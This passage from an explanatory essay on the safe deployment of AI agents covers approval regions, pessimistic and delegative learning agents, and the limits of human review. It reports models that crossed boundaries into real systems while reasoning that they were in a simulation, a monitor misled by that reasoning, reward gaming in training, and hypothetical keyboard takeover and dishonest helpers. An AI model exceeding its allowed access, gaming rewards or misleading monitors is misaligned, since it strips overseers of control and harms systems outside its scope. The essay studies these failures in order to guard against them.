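The models saw evidence that the systems were real but often discounted it. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and the models' belief that they were in a simulation. After a fuller assessment that September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated. When separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, saw the same outputs without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped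 only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

Operators therefore can't depend on the agent to notice a missing boundary. A separate monitor can also fail if it relies on the agent's account of events. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

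A long record of clean runs would not have revealed the open connection either. The first review found that a model entered real systems in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88 percent chance of missing all six. A direct test of the connection would have found the fault immediately, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

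The company also asks them to state what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which applies whether or not a connection is open. The statement "You do not have internet access" is false if someone leaves the connection open, and it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

### What should trigger a withdrawal

Operators should suspend an approval in any of these cases:

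- The agent causes harm inside the region, or nearly does.
- A measurement contradicts a certified bound.
- A check shows that a premise of the approval is false.
- The approval expires, or an event occurs that ends it.

A measurement can contradict a bound while still being well above the threshold. Suppose the robot's evidence indicates that a patch of lawn scores at least 13, and readings are off by at most 0.5. If the robot now reads 12 there, the true score is at most 12.5, so at least one of the assumptions behind the bound is false. The patch is still well above the threshold of 10, but the robot may have relied on the same false assumption to certify ground that scores below 10. Operators who wait for a reading below 10 would miss this warning.

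An alarm should suspend approvals before anyone decides whether it is genuine. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. But if alarms are frequent and usually false, people will look for ways around them, so each alarm should suspend only the approvals it casts doubt on.

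### How far to retreat

The agent should retreat to the largest region that doesn't depend on whatever failed. To find that region, operators need a record of what each approval depends on. The table compares two discoveries about the campus robot. One is a hidden drop on the lawn, which shows that the score can fall by more than 2 per metre there, and the other is a faulty stability sensor.

| Approval | What it rests on | After finding the drop | After finding the sensor fault |
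|---|---|---|---|
| Library circuit | Operators' inspection | Stays | Stays |
| Spots on the lawn with readings | The sensor | Stays | Falls |
| Lawn between those spots | The sensor and the limit of 2 per metre | Falls | Falls |
| Yard that the robot can reach only across the lawn | Operators' inspection and a safe way across | Suspended | Suspended |

The yard is as safe as before, but the robot has lost its certified way in and out. Approvals can also fail in a chain. If the robot used readings from one strip of lawn to certify a second, and readings from the second to certify a third, all three approvals depend on the same limit. If a person later inspected the third strip, its approval would no longer depend on that limit.

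If operators don't know what went wrong, they have to suspend everything that any plausible cause could affect. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found records suggesting that models might have reached the internet, and identified the first three incidents the next day. It resumed the evaluations after adding safeguards. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed manual review at the end of August.

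Operators also have to review what the agent did while the mistaken approval was in force. Anthropic's first search missed a group of test records, including those of the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and, according to its September assessment, found no further cases of similar severity.

An agent may have learned bad habits as well as done damage. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards. It discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the behavior appeared, and changed the training environments before continuing. Two months later, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for various faults. It used each flagged environment again only after fixing it and passing it through a new review.

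Retreating can be dangerous. A robot that learns of the hidden drop while it is on the lawn may be safest staying where it is until someone collects it. Halting a program halfway through a database update could leave the data unusable. Each approval should therefore include a plan for what the agent does if it loses that approval mid-task.

### Why a new version needs new evidence

Companies replace AI models every few months, and a new version may behave differently from the old one. A record of 3,000 clean road crossings is evidence about the particular agent that made them, so it may not justify giving the new version the same permissions. Evidence about the environment, such as the slope of a lawn or the fact that a network is sealed, still applies because it doesn't depend on which model is running.

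Anthropic tested this kind of difference in simulated coding tasks that let models push past a clear boundary. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to leave its test environment in 35 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5 did so in 59 percent, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. The rates mostly fell from older to newer models, so an operator who relied on the trend would have expected Mythos 5 to do better than Opus 4.8. Rates in real use may be very different, but the comparison shows that trust in one version can be misplaced in the next.

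Ordinary pre-release tests may not reveal the change. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

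A new version should therefore start with a smaller region, preferably one where people can undo its mistakes, and regain the rest by passing tests. The tests should include situations in which earlier versions failed, as well as new situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

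## Whether the agent can become better than the people who guide it

An operator who knows the campus well can keep the robot out of trouble without knowing the best way to make deliveries. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with its mentor, so they prove only that the robot will do about as well as the operator. Whether it can do better depends on the evidence it learns from.

Suppose the operator knows ten safe routes to the clinic and picks one at random each day. One takes 6 minutes and the others take 10, so the operator averages 9.6 minutes. A robot that copies the operator's habits also averages 9.6 minutes, but one that times its trips can learn to take the 6-minute route every day. If the robot may also propose routes, it might suggest a service road that the operator has never considered, which the operator can then inspect and approve. *Scalable agent alignment via reward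 modeling* (2018) similarly proposes that an agent learn a reward function from people's feedback instead of copying their actions.

### Assuming the worst and asking the mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from both rewards and a mentor. It has many models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. Its designers choose a level of pessimism, such as 95 percent. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds that level. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

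For example, the campus robot can cross a lawn or go round by the path, and it has three models of the lawn:

| Model | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground is firm | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The ground is soft in places | 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| There is an open drain | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot needs all three models to pass 95 percent. Crossing is worth 0 in the worst of them, so the robot prefers the path.

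Left to itself, the robot would never find out that the ground is firm. Before each action, it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the robot's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, the robot asks the mentor to choose the action. Suppose the robot picks firm ground and a mentor who crosses. The mentor's value is 0.3 higher, so if the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot asks 15 percent of the time. It also asks whenever all its options have a worst-case value of 0.

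If the mentor crosses several times without trouble, the probability of firm ground might rise to 97 percent. The firm-ground model alone then exceeds 95 percent, so the robot crosses every time. A mentor who takes the lawn and the path equally often averages 0.75, while the robot gets 0.9.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. They don't say how long either takes. The theorem allows the probability of asking at step t to be 1/t, which would mean about 14 questions in a million steps, or 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a bound for finite times, but they note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

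They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. Take any such event, and imagine a world that is exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. The agent can't rule this world out, because everything it has seen fits both worlds equally well. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep including this model, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it ever causes the event first, without the mentor, is at most

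(1 − pessimism level)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the imaginary world. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. They only need to know roughly how much computation it would take to recognize it, so that the agent's models include the imaginary world.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, they need a pessimism level of 99.999999 percent. The mentor can lower the required level by controlling the agent for an initial period, because good evidence raises the probability of the real world and its imaginary copy together. If w rises to one in a thousand, 99.999 percent is enough.

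All these results require the real world to be among the agent's models, and the performance results also require the mentor's policy to be among its models of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter can meet the first requirement by including every world a computer could simulate, but no computer could run the resulting agent. A practical agent would have far fewer models. If none of them included a cable under the lawn, the agent would expect no harm from driving over it, even in the worst case it considered.

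### How much better than the mentor

An agent that only imitated the mentor could also be expected to match the mentor, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. They argue that pessimism may take the agent further, but they prove this only in a toy example. The mentor flips a fair coin at each step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads on more than half of the steps, but the proof doesn't show that it always does. If each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the proof guarantees heads on only about 51 percent of steps.

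For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter suggest informally asking how often people fail to use patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what those people have seen. They think this happens very often, and a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit such patterns.

However, the safety result limits what the agent can do with them. As pessimism approaches 100 percent, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 100 percent, provided the agent can recognize such actions with the computation its models allow. The agent can still choose better than the mentor among actions the mentor sometimes takes, as the robot did on the lawn, but it would not try the service road before the mentor did.

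michaelcohen (2020), the paper's first author, expects in a forum post of the same title that more pessimism would make the agent less likely to outperform people. An agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than its mentor, and a practical approximation might lose the safety guarantee. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments on the post that such an agent might always defer and so be useless. Shah also doubts that a method that has no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

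Learning from rewards creates another risk, because the agent may outperform the mentor only on the recorded score. Suppose an operator enters a robot's rewards at a keyboard. The robot might model its reward as depending on the operator's satisfaction, or on which keys someone presses. Under the second model, taking over the keyboard would have a high expected reward. A pessimistic agent that includes both models would avoid this plan, because the plan has a low value if reward depends on satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter present this as a plausible motivation, not a proof.

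### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger result by assuming more about the person who helps. The benchmark is the best possible policy instead of the mentor's. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them must be true. In every state, the advisor must:

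- never take an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve
- take the best long-term action with a probability greater than some ε

These conditions let the agent use the advisor's behavior as a test of safety. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the advisor acts and the agent learns from the result. The agent removes hypotheses that have become very improbable and then picks another.

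The agent doesn't need to see the advisor take an action in the same state, because evidence from one state can rule out hypotheses about others. Every action it takes by itself is still one the advisor might have taken. When there are ten routes to the clinic, the advisor averages 9.6 minutes, but the 6-minute route is one the advisor might take, so the agent can learn to use it every time. An agent that always asked the advisor would keep averaging 9.6 minutes. Kosoy makes the same point with a task in which every action is safe, so even an advisor who chooses at random qualifies.

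The average loss per step is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Halving the loss therefore takes a horizon 16 times as long. This only doubles the number of questions, which grows with the fourth root of the horizon.

The number of hypotheses has a much larger effect. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, and the advisor takes the best action just over a tenth of the time. If we ignore the remaining constants, the published bound guarantees a better result than the worst possible one only when the horizon exceeds 32 million steps. With 20 hypotheses, this rises to 2.7 billion. As with SafeOpt's trial bound, the algorithm may do much better in practice.

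### Whether a person could be that advisor

People sometimes make irreversible mistakes, and Kosoy's algorithm cannot handle an advisor who does. Suppose the advisor sends the robot down an icy ramp once in 10,000 trips. The robot then counts the ramp as safe, because the advisor might choose it. If the robot wrongly believes that the ramp is the best route, it will drive down without asking.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) concedes that the requirement is unrealistic for people. It also assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe, so its model is unsuitable for studying AI that prevents catastrophes people can't. MIRI reports that Kosoy later developed a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

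The requirement that the advisor sometimes act optimally is easier to meet in routine work. An operator who takes each safe route now and then will sometimes take the best one. But an expert who has always used the same method may never try a better one, and then the theorem doesn't apply. If the expert does try it, but only one time in a thousand instead of one in ten, the horizon in the earlier example becomes about 70 times as long. The advisor must also meet both conditions in every state, including situations that no person has been in.

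In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen argued that the result seemed to cover only ergodic environments, where the agent can always get back, because part of the proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. This objection seems mistaken, because an agent that can reach every state from the start may still be unable to get back. For example, the robot can go from the library to the lake but can't return. Cohen and Hutter later described Kosoy's 2019 result in their paper as covering non-ergodic environments.

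A more serious concern is that an agent can combine ordinary human actions into something no person would do. If it takes the best of ten human options at each of ten steps, it follows a sequence that a person choosing at random would produce once in 10 billion attempts. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes a similar argument about *quantilization*, or choosing from the best fraction of the actions a person might take. The commenter thinks this is safe when the result resembles a person having a lucky day. But if the agent does it repeatedly, it may pursue its own aims through actions that each look human.

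Kosoy's theorem assumes that no action the advisor might take is ruinous in any state, so no sequence of those actions can be ruinous either. This protection fails if the description of the state leaves out something important. For example, an operator might approve each of ten small file transfers without seeing that together they disclose a whole database. According to the commenter, Kosoy replied that another version of the method avoids the problem by relying on a person to judge how good the expected results are. That version therefore depends on how well the person can judge.

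### StageOpt and a patient with a spinal cord injury

An agent that learns from direct measurements can make better choices than experts would have. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) tested this in spinal cord stimulation, where electrical pulses help people with severe injuries move again. A bad setting can be painful or set back a patient's rehabilitation.

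Their algorithm, StageOpt, is a version of SafeOpt with two separate stages. In the first, it tries only expanders. In the second, it uses an ordinary optimization method to look for the best setting inside the region. Comfort and benefit can therefore have different scales, and doctors can ask only about comfort during the first stage. StageOpt's guarantees are similar to SafeOpt's. In simulations, its region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found good settings sooner.

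The clinical test involved one tetraplegic patient, who did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the stimulation pattern across a 32-channel electrode and learned from comparisons which patterns worked best. For each pattern, the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. The average trend in its results passed the physicians' best choice after about 400 trials, which would be about seven weeks into the test if the trials were evenly spaced. Sui and colleagues also report that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did, but they don't give the size of the physicians' region in the main text.

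This is good evidence that the method can outperform experts, but it comes from a single patient. Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's condition and responses stayed the same. If ten weeks of practice strengthened the patient's grip, patterns tried late would look better than patterns tried early, whether the method or an expert chose them. The safety record is also short. By the zero-failure rule, 564 independent trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 190 are unsafe, and repeated trials on one person are not independent.

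StageOpt could outperform the physicians because each trial quickly showed how a pattern affected both comfort and grip. The physicians didn't need to know why a pattern worked or whether they would have chosen it.

### When nobody can judge the proposal

Suppose a coding agent proposes a faster encryption routine. The operators can measure its speed in an afternoon, but ordinary use won't reveal a security flaw, which can stay hidden until an attacker finds it. A reviewer who isn't a cryptographer can only reject the routine or guess whether it is secure.

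How much a review is worth can be calculated. If a reviewer approves safe proposals with probability a and unsafe ones with probability b, then

odds that an approved proposal is safe = odds beforehand × a/b.

Suppose nine in ten proposals are safe, so the odds that a proposal is safe are 9 to 1. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 86 percent of legitimate requests and 24 percent of unsafe ones. The ratio of these approval rates is about 3.6, which raises the odds for an approved proposal to 32 to 1. For at most 1 in 1,000 approved proposals to be unsafe, operators need a ratio of at least 111. A reviewer who can't tell safe proposals from unsafe ones approves both equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. This reviewer may be fully alert, so reducing approval fatigue with shorter queues won't solve the problem.

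Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is too complicated for the mentor to carry out by accident. A person's demonstrations can therefore be safe even when the person can't reliably judge unfamiliar plans. The agent can choose better than people do among the actions they would take, or it can try something new that they can measure or judge. The trusted region stops growing where people can neither measure nor judge new behavior.

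### Whether help for the reviewer raises the limit

One response is to give the reviewer expert or automated help. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for this in research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It presents work that people can check through experiments or formal methods as the most promising to automate. People could have AI do much of that work, then use the results to help them automate the rest safely. For the encryption routine, the agent could supply a proof that the new code always gives the same output as the old. A simple program can check each step of the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote it.

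The case against is that using a helper only moves the problem, because somebody has to judge the helper. Cohen and Hutter's warning concerns a mentor who watches an agent act, but a person who reads a helper's report can miss a danger in the same way. Suppose an honest helper would classify every proposal correctly, but there is a 5 percent chance that the helper is dishonest and approves everything. Approval is then at most 1/0.05, or 20, times as likely for a safe proposal as for an unsafe one, which raises the odds that a proposal is safe from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1. To reach the target of 1 in 1,000, the operators would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the helper is honest. A good record on proposals they can check is weak evidence of honesty if a dishonest helper would lie only about proposals they can't check.

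Help does raise the limit when the reviewer can check the helper's work, as with the proof. But the reviewer still has to know what requirements the code must meet. A routine can produce the right output and still reveal the key through how long it takes to run, and a proof that the output is correct would not rule this out. The essay accepts that some research can't be checked by experiment or proof, and calls failure "unfortunately plausible".
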